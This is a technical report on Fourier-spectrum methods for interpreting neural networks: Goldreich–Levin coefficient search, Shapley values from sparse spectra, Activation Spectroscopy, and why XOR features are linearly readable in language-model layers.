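We can use the same sample to estimate many coefficients. With 100 inputs, there are 166,751 sets of at most three inputs. To estimate all their coefficients to within 0.05 at once, with 99% confidence, we divide the allowed 1% chance of failure by 166,751, which raises the sample size only to about 13,900. O'Donnell describes the Low-Degree Algorithm, which estimates every coefficient up to some degree and takes the sign of the resulting sum. Each row with the wrong sign has a squared error of at least 1, so the share of wrong rows is at most the sum's mean squared error. The method works if nearly all the function's weight is at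 low degree, and training often favors such functions.

By the same calculation, about 60,000 samples would be enough to estimate all 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients to within 0.05. A sample of that size is manageable, but computing 2¹⁰⁰ averages from it is infeasible.

### The Goldreich–Levin search

Goldreich and Levin solved this problem in 1989 for use in cryptography. According to *Finding Significant Fourier Coefficients* (2016), Kushilevitz and Mansour then extended the method to real-valued functions and were the first to treat functions with several large coefficients explicitly. Rubinfeld and Peng describe the method in *Lecture 18* (2026) as an exhaustive search with good pruning. It finds every coefficient of size at least τ.

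1. Put all 2ⁿ sets of inputs in one bucket.
2. Take the inputs in order. For each input, split every bucket into the sets that leave it out and the sets that contain it.
3. Estimate the weight of each new bucket, which is the sum of the squared coefficients of its sets, to within τ²/4.
4. Discard every bucket whose estimate is below ¾τ².
5. After the last input, each remaining bucket holds one set. Estimate its coefficient directly and report it if its size is at least ¾τ.

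A coefficient of size τ adds τ² to the weight of every bucket that contains its set, so the search never discards that set if the estimates are accurate enough. The buckets at each stage don't overlap, and each one that survives has a true weight of at least τ²/2. By Parseval's identity, at most 2/τ² buckets can therefore survive each stage for a Boolean function. For τ = 0.1, the search keeps at most 200 buckets per stage, however many inputs there are.

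The first buckets hold 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets each, so we need a way to weigh a bucket without looking at its sets one by one. Suppose the search has dealt with the first k inputs, and S is the group of them that a bucket's sets contain. Draw random values z for the other inputs, then two independent random settings y and y′ of the first k. Run the network on both inputs and compute

f(y, z)·χ_S(y) · f(y′, z)·χ_S(y′).

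The average of this number is the bucket's weight. For fixed z, averaging f(y, z)χ_S(y) over y removes every term except those whose first part is S, and leaves Σ f̂(S ∪ T)χ_T(z), where T runs over the sets of later inputs. Since y and y′ are independent, the average of the product over both is the square of this sum. Averaging the square over z gives Σ f̂(S ∪ T)², again by Parseval's identity.

The last step of Rubinfeld and Peng's pseudocode for the search compares the signed estimate with the threshold, which would drop every negative coefficient. It should compare the estimate's absolute value instead.

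The number of network runs grows roughly as n/τ⁶, because there can be about n/τ² weighings and each takes about 1/τ⁴ samples. With 100 inputs and τ = 0.1, the worst case is about 400 billion runs. *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) credits Bshouty and colleagues with a related algorithm that needs about n/τ² runs, times a logarithmic factor.

All these searches choose their own inputs, because estimating the weight of a group of coefficients requires pairs of inputs that agree on z. When there are many input bits, a random dataset rarely contains such a pair. Rubinfeld and Peng note that nobody knows an efficient search that uses only uniformly random examples. An analyst who has the network doesn't face this limitation, since they can run it on any input.

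### A search by hand

Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) test their method on a function of four bits in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*. The function equals +1 if x₃ and x₄ are both +1, if the values never increase from x₁ to x₄, or if they never decrease, and −1 otherwise. The fast transform gives the function's Fourier coefficients.

| Coefficient | Sets |
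|---|---|
| +5/8 | x₃x₄ |
| +3/8 | x₁x₂, x₂x₃ |
| −3/8 | x₁x₄ |
| +1/8 | constant, x₁, x₃, x₄, x₁x₃, x₁x₃x₄ |
| −1/8 | x₂, x₂x₄, x₁x₂x₃, x₁x₂x₄, x₂x₃x₄, x₁x₂x₃x₄ |

The squares sum to (25 + 3·9 + 12·1)/64 = 1, as Parseval's identity requires.

Let τ be 3/8. A coefficient of this size has weight 9/64, so the search discards any bucket below 6.75/64. The next table gives exact weights in units of 1/64 and labels each bucket by the inputs chosen so far.

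| After input | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | none: 40; x₁: 24 | |
| x₂ | none: 28; x₂: 12; x₁: 12; x₁x₂: 12 | |
| x₃ | x₃: 26; x₂x₃: 10; x₁: 10; x₁x₂: 10 | none, x₂, x₁x₃, x₁x₂x₃: 2 each |
| x₄ | x₃x₄: 25; x₂x₃: 9; x₁x₄: 9; x₁x₂: 9 | x₃, x₂x₃x₄, x₁, x₁x₂x₄: 1 each |

The search finds the four large coefficients after weighing 22 buckets. With τ at 5/8, it would find only x₃x₄.

For a table of sixteen rows, sampling is much more work than reading every row, since estimating 22 weights takes about 600,000 runs. But suppose we add 96 irrelevant inputs after x₄. Each one makes the search split four buckets again, which adds only eight weight estimates, so the search needs 790 estimates in total for a table that now has 2¹⁰⁰ rows.

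The influence of each input is the total weight of the sets that contain it. For x₁, the sets x₁x₂ and x₁x₄ have weight 9/64 each and the other six sets have 1/64 each, for a total of 24/64 = 3/8. The same calculation gives 3/8 for x₂ and 5/8 each for x₃ and x₄.

### Shapley values from a sparse spectrum

With a short list of coefficients, explaining a single prediction also takes little computation. A popular method, SHAP, gives each input a Shapley value for one prediction. As before, an input's credit is the average change it causes over all orders of switching, but here the inputs switch from their values in a background input x to their values in x*, the input we want to explain. SHAP then averages the credit over a set of background inputs. Computing this directly involves every subset of the inputs.

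Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2024), in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*, found a formula without that sum. For a single parity it is easy to derive. Let m be the number of inputs in S at which x and x* differ. Each replacement of such an input flips the parity's sign. If m is even, the sign ends where it began, and the positive and negative credits cancel on average. If m is odd, the parity changes by −2χ_S(x) in total, and the m inputs share this change equally because the parity treats them alike. Both cases give

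credit for input i = (χ_S(x*) − χ_S(x))/m

if i is in S and its value differs between x and x*, and zero otherwise. The credit for the whole function is the sum of these, each multiplied by f̂(S). The formula needs coefficients defined as averages, as here. Gorji and colleagues define theirs to be √(2ⁿ) times larger but leave the correcting factor out of their final formula.

For example, suppose the inputs to three-bit majority are all false in the background and all true in the input being explained. Each linear term ½xᵢ changes by −1, which counts toward xᵢ alone. The term −½x₁x₂x₃ changes by +1, which is split equally among the three inputs. Each input's Shapley value is therefore −1 + ⅓ = −⅔, and the three values add up to −2, the change in the output.

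If the background consists of all inputs equally, the average simplifies further. The term on S then contributes f̂(S)χ_S(x*)/|S| to each of its inputs.

Gorji and colleagues first fit a sparse Fourier expansion to a network, using an algorithm that needs about nk network runs if the function has n inputs and only k nonzero terms. They then apply the formula to each prediction, which takes about n·D·k operations for a background of D examples. Their four datasets have 13 to 236 binary inputs. Two of the models are neural networks with three hidden layers of 300 neurons, and the others are ensembles of decision trees.

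The Fourier method was 10 to 10,000 times faster than LinRegShap, which estimates Shapley values by sampling subsets. On the neural networks, it was 10 to 100 times faster and more accurate than DeepLift, which uses the network's internal activations. At similar speeds, it was more accurate in three of four settings than FastShap, which trains a second network to predict the Shapley values. Keeping more terms reliably improved the Fourier method, while enlarging FastShap's network did not reliably improve FastShap.

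These speeds appear to describe only the second step. Gorji and colleagues say the first step usually takes the most computation, so the gain depends on having many predictions to explain. They also tested how well the Fourier representation fit the network on uniformly random bit strings. They encode each categorical feature with one bit per category, and exactly one of those bits is true. Only 20 of the roughly one million possible settings for a 20-category feature are valid, so a good score on random strings is weak evidence of a good fit on valid ones.

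### From inputs to hidden units

The same search can start at a hidden layer. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, which suggests that networks encode some features in the joint state of a group of neurons. Reing and colleagues look for such groups with a method called Activation Spectroscopy, or ActSpec. They reduce each unit's activation in a chosen layer to one of two values and treat the rest of the network, up to one logit, as a pseudo-Boolean function of these bits. A set of units with a large coefficient is a candidate for joint encoding.

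The majority network from the beginning of this report has two hidden units, A and B. Let a be −1 when A is active and +1 when A is zero, and define b in the same way for B. Only three of the four combinations of a and b occur, because B's total is always 2 lower than A's.

| A | B | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| active | zero | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| zero | zero | +1 | +1 | −1 |
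| zero | active | +1 | −1 | never occurs |

A Fourier expansion needs a value in the last row. Reing and colleagues could have run the rest of the network on the missing pattern, but they argue that its output on patterns it never meets is practically useless as evidence of its normal behavior. They set the function to zero there instead. Among all functions that match the network on the observed patterns, this one has the least total spectral weight. Here it is

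¼ − ¾a − ¼b − ¼ab.

The output is −a on the three patterns that occur. Putting −1 in the last row would have made the expansion exactly −a. The zero there causes the other three terms, including a pair term for two units that don't need to act together.

### What making units binary loses

In this network, A is 4 when all three inputs are +1 and 2 when exactly two are. Both values count as active, so the bit a alone doesn't determine A's value. The two bits together do, because B is active only in the first case. Reing and colleagues respond similarly to the objection that binary states lose information. In every experiment they ran, each joint pattern of bits corresponded to a single vector of activations. They are unsure how widely this holds.

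With many units, the check would pass almost regardless of what the network computed. If 100 units were on or off independently with equal probability, 60,000 examples would almost certainly produce 60,000 different patterns. Each pattern would then correspond to a single set of activations, even if the output depended entirely on how strongly the units fired. The check shows that the function of the bits is well defined on the data, but it could still be much more complicated than the function the network computes from the activations.

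### Redundant sets

When the data cover only part of the truth table, different parities can have the same value on every observed row. Reing and colleagues give an example with five variables.

| Observed row | f | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Second | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Third | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Fourth | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

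The function f is zero on 28 of the 32 rows. On the other four, f equals x₃, x₄ and x₁x₂. It also equals x₁x₂x₃x₄, because x₃x₄ is +1 on those rows. Since x₅ is also +1 there, multiplying any of these four products by x₅ doesn't change its value. So eight sets of variables have the same coefficient, 4/32 = ⅛, and the other 24 have coefficient zero. One of the eight sets contains all five variables, although x₃ alone predicts the output on the four nonzero rows.

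Reing and colleagues explain the five-way term by saying that x₃ matches x₁x₂x₄x₅ on the data. That product is +1 on all four rows, so this is a mistake. The product that matches x₃ is x₁x₂x₅.

ActSpec adds a test to the Goldreich–Levin search to remove redundant terms. Before adding a variable to a set, it computes the variable's inner product with the parity of every subset of the variables already in the set, over the observed rows. If the sum of the squared inner products exceeds a second threshold γ, it rejects the variable. It estimates this sum with the same sampling method it uses to estimate a bucket's weight.

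In the example, x₂ has inner product zero with both x₁ and the constant, so the set x₁x₂ passes. Adding x₃ fails because x₃ equals x₁x₂, and x₅ fails everywhere because it equals the constant. Three of the eight sets remain: x₁x₂, x₃ and x₄. They describe the output on these rows equally well, and no calculation on the four rows can determine which one a network uses. An analyst would have to change x₃ and x₄ separately and run the network on the resulting inputs, which are the kind that ActSpec excludes.

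The filter works poorly for units that are rarely active. A unit that is on in 1% of the data has an average of 0.98, so its inner product with the constant is nearly 1 and it looks redundant, even if it determines the output whenever it is on. Subtracting each unit's average first, as the biased basis does, would avoid this.

### Do the guarantees survive?

Reing and colleagues say that the sampling guarantees of Goldreich–Levin still hold on restricted data, because a uniform sample of the observed patterns gives each coefficient up to a constant factor. This reasoning is correct for a single coefficient, which equals D/2ⁿ times the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over the D observed patterns.

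The argument is incomplete for the search. The number of buckets is limited because the squared coefficients sum to 1. But if we remove the factor D/2ⁿ, so that a perfect match on the data again counts as 1, the squares sum to 2ⁿ/D when f is ±1 on the data. This sum is 8 in the five-variable example, one for each matching set, and about 2 × 10²⁵ for 100 units and 60,000 patterns. Parseval's identity then sets no useful limit on the number of large coefficients, so the redundancy filter has to do nearly all the pruning.

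Estimating a bucket's weight is also harder. The standard estimate needs pairs of patterns that agree on all the units not yet considered, and a dataset with many units has almost no such pairs. When no two observed patterns agree on all of those units, all buckets at that stage have the same weight, so the weights can't guide the search. ActSpec may still find useful sets in practice, but the classical theorem doesn't explain why it would.

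### Comparison with attribution methods

For their synthetic tests, Reing and colleagues built two networks that compute the four-bit function. The first has six layers with hand-set weights and computes all sixteen parities. The second has three layers and learned the function with a mean squared error of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. They then trained networks with one extra input that is always +1, and with 96 extra inputs of random noise.

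Reing and colleagues compared ActSpec with eight methods that score the importance of each input. Saliency uses the size of the output's gradient, and Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline. Feature Ablation replaces one input at a time with a baseline value. Most of these methods score the inputs for one prediction at a time, so the researchers averaged the scores over all samples.

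They took influence as the correct answer. As shares of the total, the influences are 3/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 5/16. The table gives the total variation distance from these shares for ActSpec and four of the other methods. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences.

| Method | Hand-set | Learned | Constant input | Noise, 1,000 samples | Noise, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.166 | 0.246 | 0.250 |
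| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.389 | 0.377 | 0.467 |
| Feature Ablation | 0.156 | 0.072 | 0.421 | 0.441 | 0.485 |
| Shapley values | 0.156 | 0.052 | 0.475 | too slow | too slow |
| ActSpec | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.188 |

ActSpec has the smallest distance in every column, even compared with the methods omitted here. But the test favors ActSpec, because influence is a sum of squared Fourier coefficients and ActSpec estimates those coefficients directly. The other methods measure something else, so a distance above zero isn't necessarily an error. Giving all four inputs equal importance results in a distance of 0.125, which is smaller than most of the methods achieve on the hand-set network.

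ActSpec's distances of exactly zero also depend on a correction for the small coefficients. Reing and colleagues say that the four largest coefficients are enough, since the rest of the weight is uniform. Those four alone give influences in the ratio 18 : 18 : 34 : 34, which is a distance of about 0.03 from the exact answer. Reaching the exact answer requires adding 6/64 to each input's influence to account for the twelve small coefficients, and this works only because they are all the same size.

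The Shapley scores were probably computed with a baseline such as zero, which isn't a valid bit. If the method had used only ±1 values, its scores would depend only on the truth table and the background inputs. The two networks have the same truth table, yet their distances are 0.156 and 0.052. Calculating the Shapley values from the sixteen coefficients, with all sixteen inputs as background, and averaging their absolute values gives a distance of 0.03 for each network.

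In the test with a constant input, the attribution methods rated that input as important, often the most important. Reing and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards "active" variables. However, an input that is always +1 acts like a bias term in the network, so training may give it large weights. Replacing it with zero would then change the output, and Feature Ablation reports this correctly. Gorji and colleagues describe a similar dispute about Shapley values, over whether explanations should be true to the model or to the data. ActSpec's explanations are true to the data.

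The noise results are about what would be expected from sampling error. With 50 samples, Reing and colleagues found that only the largest terms, such as x₃x₄, appeared consistently. If each estimate averages products of ±1, as in the standard search, its standard error is up to 0.03 with 1,000 samples and up to 0.14 with 50. The term x₃x₄ has weight 0.39, but the three terms with coefficients of size 3/8 have weight 0.14 each, about the same as the maximum standard error with 50 samples.

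### Digits and dropout

Reing and colleagues applied ActSpec to a three-layer network that classifies MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with each pixel set to black or white. On 0s and 8s alone, the method selected pixels in the inner bar of the 8. On 1s and 7s, it selected the top bar of the 7 and pixels related to its width and angle. On all ten digits, it selected pixels around each digit's general outline. In contrast, Saliency and Integrated Gradients highlighted roughly the same pixels for the pairs as for the full set.

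The selected pixels make sense, but they may reflect the digits more than the network. ActSpec sets the function to zero outside the data, so its result for the input layer depends only on the network's outputs on the supplied images. Two networks with the same outputs on those images get the same pixels, even if one relies on the bar of the 8 and the other on a feature that merely occurs alongside it.

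Reing and colleagues next examined the units inside the network while varying dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the units at each training step. With more dropout, ActSpec returned smaller sets, and more units were redundant with those sets. They explain that a network that may lose any unit has to concentrate the relevant information in few units and keep copies of it in others.

This is plausible, but the two results are not independent. The filter rejects a unit that is redundant with the rest of its set, so more redundancy alone could make the sets smaller, even if the network's encoding were just as spread out.

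### A language model

The last experiment used a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned to recognize emotions in sentences. Reing and colleagues ran ActSpec on the fully connected part of layer 10 and obtained a small collection of sets of up to four neurons. They tested the sets on 6,400 of the 43,410 training sentences by setting active neurons to zero and inactive ones to their average activation at every token.

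Changing at least one of the sets altered the predicted emotion in 32.4% of cases. To judge this figure we would need the rate for random sets of the same sizes, which Reing and colleagues don't report. Trying several sets on each sentence also makes a change more likely.

In 0.96% of cases, changing individual neurons had a different result from changing the group. In one sentence about a horror podcast, changing neuron 700 altered the prediction, but changing neurons 436, 700 and 744 together did not. Reing and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that the joint state of the neurons matters. *SPEX* (2025), which presents a method for explaining language models through interactions between features, warns users of such tools against over-interpreting the results, and that warning applies here. Suppose changing neuron 700 lowers a logit by 2 and changing the other two raises it by 2.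 Changing the group then has no effect on the prediction while changing neuron 700 alone does, even though the logit is a plain sum with no pair terms. To show an interaction, an experiment would have to compare the change in the logit for the whole group with the sum of the changes for its members.

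## Why can XOR be read from a layer that was not trained to compute it?

A simpler way to look for joint encoding is to train a linear probe, a readout fitted to predict a feature of the input from a layer's activations. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the feature is linearly readable from that layer. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) trained probes on a language model to predict the XOR of two seemingly unrelated features. He expected the probes to fail, which would have refuted a claim by Rohin Shah, but they succeeded.

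### The original experiments

Marks tested LLaMA-2-13B on 3,000 short statements that a city is or is not in some country. He put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. For each statement, he recorded the 5,120 activations at layer 14 on the final period. Each statement had three binary features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true.

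The probes for XORs of these features had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on the fifth of the data that Marks held out. The baseline is 75%, because a probe can compute OR from the two features alone, and OR agrees with XOR on three of the four input combinations. Marks then subtracted each group's average activation from the negated and the unnegated statements. After this, "not" could no longer be read, but the XOR of "not" and "Alice" still could. His probes were also nearly perfect on random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

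The XOR of "not" and "true" has an obvious use because it indicates whether the city is in the named country. The city is in that country exactly when the statement is true and unnegated, or false and negated. The XOR of "true" and "banana" doesn't correspond to any such fact.

Informal replications in the comments had mixed results. In a different language model, probes for "Alice" and for the sentiment of Amazon reviews were each over 90% accurate, but the probe for their XOR reached at most 75%. In the much smaller Pythia-70m, XOR probes exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer and at one point in training. These early results are on models that are now old, and they don't show that every language model makes every XOR readable.

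### Why it seemed to threaten probes

Suppose we train a probe to predict x₁ on data where x₂ is always false, so x₂ = +1. On that data, x₁ and x₁x₂ are equal. If the layer encodes both equally strongly in perpendicular directions, the probe learns x₁ + x₁x₂. On data where x₂ = −1, the two terms cancel and the probe does no better than chance. Any feature that is constant in training could make a probe fail in this way, yet probes often work on new kinds of data.

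The argument works only if the two directions are equally strong. If the activations vary only r times as much along the XOR direction, the probe with the smallest weights learns x₁ + r²x₁x₂. Changing x₂ to −1 gives (1 − r²)x₁, which still has the correct sign whenever r is below 1. Marks found some evidence that XORs are weaker. "Not" and "Alice" appeared along the first and third principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth. He had no satisfying explanation for the difference.

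He also worried about how many readable XORs the claim implies. If the XOR of any two readable features is readable, so is the XOR of that result with a third feature, and n features lead to about 2ⁿ readable XORs. A commenter proved that this growth has a limit. By a theorem of Forster, making every XOR of n independent bits readable takes at least 2^(n/2) dimensions, so 5,120 activations and a constant are enough for at most 24 features. The claim can therefore hold for many pairs, but not for all combinations of the features in a large model.

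### A pair term spread over many neurons

Averaged over all other inputs, the activations of a layer are a vector that depends on x₁ and x₂ alone, and we can expand it like any other function:

h = h₀ + h₁x₁ + h₂x₂ + h₁₂x₁x₂.

Each entry of h₁₂ is one neuron's pair coefficient. An XOR readout has to cancel h₁ and h₂ while keeping some of h₁₂, which is possible exactly when h₁₂ is not a linear combination of h₁ and h₂.

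A ReLU's pair term, x₁x₂, comes from the bend in the function. Other active inputs shift a neuron's total by different amounts in different examples, so nearly every neuron that receives both x₁ and x₂ has some pair term, though it is usually small. Suppose the other inputs add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and the weights w₁ and w₂ are small compared with σ. The coefficient on x₁ is then about w₁/2, and the coefficient on x₁x₂ is about 0.4w₁w₂/σ. With weights a tenth the size of σ, the pair coefficient is about 8% of the linear one. If the noise is independent from neuron to neuron, reading XOR as reliably as x₁ takes roughly 150 times as many neurons.

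So in a wide layer XOR can be readable without any neuron specializing in it, and much weaker than the features it combines.

### The Universal-AND problem

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) poses a toy problem called Universal-AND. A layer of ReLU neurons receives m input bits, at most s of which are true at once, and a readout must recover the AND of every pair. One neuron per pair would be enough, since ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − 1) is the AND of two 0/1 inputs, but 100 inputs would then need 4,950 neurons. The problem is to find how few neurons are enough when true inputs are rare.

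In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on this problem, mostly with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and exactly three true inputs per example. Both inputs of a given pair are true in only about one example in 1,650, so a network could get a low error by always answering "false". He therefore weighted the loss so that pairs with zero, one or two true inputs counted equally. He also used weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

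After training, each neuron used only two values for its 100 input weights, one positive and one negative, with no visible pattern in which inputs got which value. Typical values were 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. Every neuron contributed to every output, even when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own.

The circuit depended on sparsity. When ten or more inputs were true, some networks, especially narrow ones, either added the two inputs, giving about 0.4(v₁ + v₂), or kept the first layer at its random starting values and learned only the readout.

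### AND and XOR from the same activations

For any two inputs v₁ and v₂, the neurons fall into four classes according to their weights on those inputs. The next table shows their outputs when all other inputs are false and the bias is 0.05, a value Newgas chose for illustration.

| Class | Weights on v₁, v₂ | Share of neurons | Both false | Only v₂ true | Only v₁ true | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
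| A | 0.1, 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.1, −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| B2 | −0.25, 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.25, −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shares are calculated assuming that each weight is positive with probability 0.75. The paper's formula for the share of class C is a misprint and should be 0.25².

Converting the inputs to ±1 and averaging gives the four spectra. The last two rows are readouts, in which each letter stands for the average activation of that class.

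| Signal | Constant | x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| B1 | 0.05 | −0.025 | 0.05 | −0.025 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| C | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | ¼ | −¼ | −¼ | ¼ |
| (20/3)(B1 + B2) − (40/3)C | ½ | 0 | 0 | −½ |

The first readout is AND and the second is XOR, both with outputs of 0 and 1. The neurons are the same in both cases. Class A has no pair term because its four totals are all positive, so the XOR readout uses only the other three classes.

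Since the four spectra are linearly independent, every function of the two inputs, including XOR, has a readout that computes it. Newgas notes that the same argument works for three inputs and eight classes, although the error grows quickly.

Other true inputs add noise. Each one shifts a neuron's total by 0.1 or −0.25, which is as large as the differences in the table. The readout works because it averages over many neurons, whose shifts differ. Averaging helps the XOR readout less because its largest total weight is on class C, which has only about 60 of the 1,000 neurons. The XOR readout's formula follows from the noise-free table, so it proves that the layer contains the information but doesn't measure how accurately a probe would recover XOR from the trained network.

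### The sparse construction

Hänni and colleagues had proposed a different solution. Each neuron gives weight 1 to a small random subset of the inputs and weight 0 to the rest. Its bias is −1, so it fires only when at least two inputs in its subset are true. To read the AND of a pair, we average the neurons whose subsets contain both inputs. With d neurons, each input is connected to a given neuron with probability log²m/√d, and the number of neurons needed for a fixed error grows only as a power of log m.

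When all other inputs are false, AND can be read from this layer alone but XOR cannot. The neurons connected to both inputs compute ¼ − ¼x₁ − ¼x₂ + ¼x₁x₂, and every other neuron outputs zero. The linear terms and the pair term always come in the same proportion, so no readout can cancel the linear terms and keep the pair term. The whole layer outputs zero both when neither input is true and when only one is, but XOR must distinguish these cases. If a probe also has access to the original inputs, it can compute XOR as v₁ + v₂ − 2(v₁ AND v₂). Probes often have this access in a language model, because each layer adds its output to a running total. Otherwise, reading XOR depends on other true inputs making some neurons fire.

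Lower readout error may explain why training produced the dense circuit rather than the sparse one. Newgas estimates that the variance of this error is proportional to s²/d for the dense circuit and to s/(√d·log²m) for the sparse one. The dense circuit's neurons are noisier, but the readout averages over many more of them. By this estimate, the dense circuit has lower error variance when s grows more slowly than √d/log²m.

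The estimate is for very large networks and is of little use for the ones he trained. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, √d/log²m is about 1.5, which is less than the three true inputs he used. The sparse recipe would also barely be sparse, since it would connect each neuron to about 67% of the inputs. His other explanation is more convincing at this size. Weight decay penalizes a few large weights more than many small ones, so it favors circuits that spread each computation over all neurons.

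### Larger weights for XOR

The toy model also suggests why probes generalize. In the noise-free table, the readout for v₁ is

4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C.

The paper prints this with B1 and B2 swapped, which gives v₂ instead. The class totals are at most 4 in magnitude, compared with 20/3 and 40/3 for XOR. Newgas argues that a probe trained with a penalty on its weights will therefore usually learn v₁ rather than XOR when both fit the data.

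The difference remains if we choose the best readout for each function. If the readout may add a constant, the smallest weights that give XOR have a Euclidean norm about 2.6 times that of the smallest weights for v₁. For AND, the ratio is about 1.3. These figures and the next ones are this report's own calculations from the table, and they ignore other true inputs.

We can also run the experiment that worried Marks. Take the probe with the smallest weights that outputs 0 and 1 for v₁ when v₂ is false. Its spectrum is

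0.71 − 0.47x₁ − 0.21x₂ − 0.03x₁x₂.

The probe has learned about fourteen times as much of x₁ as of the XOR. When v₂ becomes true, its outputs are 0.48 and 1.35, so a threshold at ½ still gives the right answers, although 0.48 is only just below it. Most of the shift in the outputs comes from the linear term in x₂, so in this model ordinary overlap between two features is a bigger risk to the probe's accuracy than XOR.

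Newgas says in a footnote that the preference may reverse for some shares of positive weights if the penalty is on absolute rather than squared weights, but he gives no example. With the activations in the table, the absolute weights sum to 13.3 for v₁ and 26.7 for XOR whatever the shares are, so a reversal would also require different activations.

### Random weights and rival explanations

If pair terms arise whenever a ReLU neuron receives two inputs, random weights should be enough to make XOR readable. Hänni and colleagues prove a closely related result. In a wide enough layer with Gaussian weights and no biases, a readout can recover the AND of every pair of sparse inputs with small error. The readout weights each neuron by the sign of its pair coefficient, adding neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracting the others. The single inputs are also readable, so XOR is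 too. Newgas froze the first layer at random values, trained only the readout for AND, and got a similar pattern of readout weights. Compared with the random weights, the learned two-valued weights reduced the loss only by a constant factor.

The result in LLaMA was different. Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter tensors, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the statistics of the weights. "Alice" and "not" remained readable, but the probe for their XOR reached at most 75% accuracy. He concluded that chance alone does not explain why XORs are readable in the trained model.

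These findings are compatible because the theorem applies only when there are enough neurons for small pair terms to stand out from the noise, and the probe had only 2,400 training examples for 5,120 activations. The two words may also be only a small part of the signal that reaches the final period in a shuffled model. Another commenter passed random ±1 inputs through ten random ReLU layers, and XOR became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Copies increase a feature's share of each neuron's total input, and the pair term grows with the product of the two features' contributions.

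So training made the XORs easier to read, and the commenters disagreed about how.

- Marks leaned towards useful conjunctions. A model may compute "first name Michael and last name Jordan" because it needs to, which would make the XOR of the two features readable as well. For unrelated features, a probe would have to combine many conjunctions that are each slightly correlated with the right one. He found it surprising that this could give near-perfect accuracy.
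- Another proposal was interference. If two features compete for the same attention heads or neurons, the model encodes each one slightly differently when the other is present. In the expansion of h, that difference is h₁₂, so this is the pair-term explanation extended to attention.
- A third was speculative computation. Early layers have little information about which functions later layers will need, so it might pay to compute many of them. If so, XORs without a use should disappear when training rewards sparse activations or compresses the model into a smaller one.
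- Shah thought that both accident and usefulness played a part, and that XORs of more features would be progressively weaker. He pointed out that combining a feature with "not" may be exactly what a model needs to do.

Newgas's circuit supports the view that XOR is readable by accident, as a side effect of training. Training on AND made XOR readable even though nothing rewarded it. A result can therefore depend on training without training having selected for it.

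### Readable, computed for a purpose, or used

The dispute mixes three claims. The first is that XOR can be read from a layer. Probes test this, and the original experiments are good evidence for it in LLaMA-2-13B. The second is that training produced XOR for a purpose. The shuffled model rules out pure chance in that case, but the Universal-AND network shows that a by-product would pass the same test. The third is that later layers use XOR. Testing this requires changing the activations and observing the output, which none of the XOR experiments did.

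Hänni and colleagues draw the same distinction and suggest that their random layers could explain the LLaMA result. They warn that a successful probe may not be strong evidence that a model uses a concept, even if the probe's direction explains most of the variance.

The probe may also learn the labels itself instead of finding a feature. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a standard check, the control task, in which each word type gets a random label that a probe can only memorize. The XOR of "Alice" and "not" resembles a control task because it attaches an arbitrary label to combinations of words. If a probe predicts this XOR with high accuracy, then high accuracy on other features is weaker evidence that the layer represents them.

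Later work has measured how much the features a probe reads differ from those the model uses, although for features other than XOR. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that predicts "true" or "false" from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent each set of activations as a sum of a few features. The features most aligned with the probe and those that most affected the model's answers overlapped by only about 12%. Removing the features in both groups flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features aligned with the probe but not among those that most affected the answers, and 1% for random features.

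*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied transformers that process sequences of nested brackets. Probes could decode the nesting depth, the distance between brackets, and the most recent unclosed bracket. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking attention to the unclosed bracket destroyed it. These are different kinds of intervention, so the sizes of their effects aren't strictly comparable, but the first shows that depth and distance were not needed, although probes could decode them.

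A probe can also read information from places where the model no longer uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the last layers, probes could read the count from many parts of the image, but attention apparently no longer carried it to the position that produces the answer.

The same kind of test on XOR would be harder to interpret. AND contains the term ¼x₁x₂, so removing h₁₂ from Newgas's layer would change the AND readout to ¼ − ¼x₁ − ¼x₂, with values −¼, ¼, ¼ and ¾ instead of 0, 0, 0 and 1. An analyst could take this change as evidence that the network uses XOR, when it uses only AND. To distinguish the two cases, the analyst would also have to change h₁ and h₂, because a later layer that uses XOR responds only to the pair term, while one that uses AND responds to all three terms equally.

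## Can a network be built so that its spectrum is readable?

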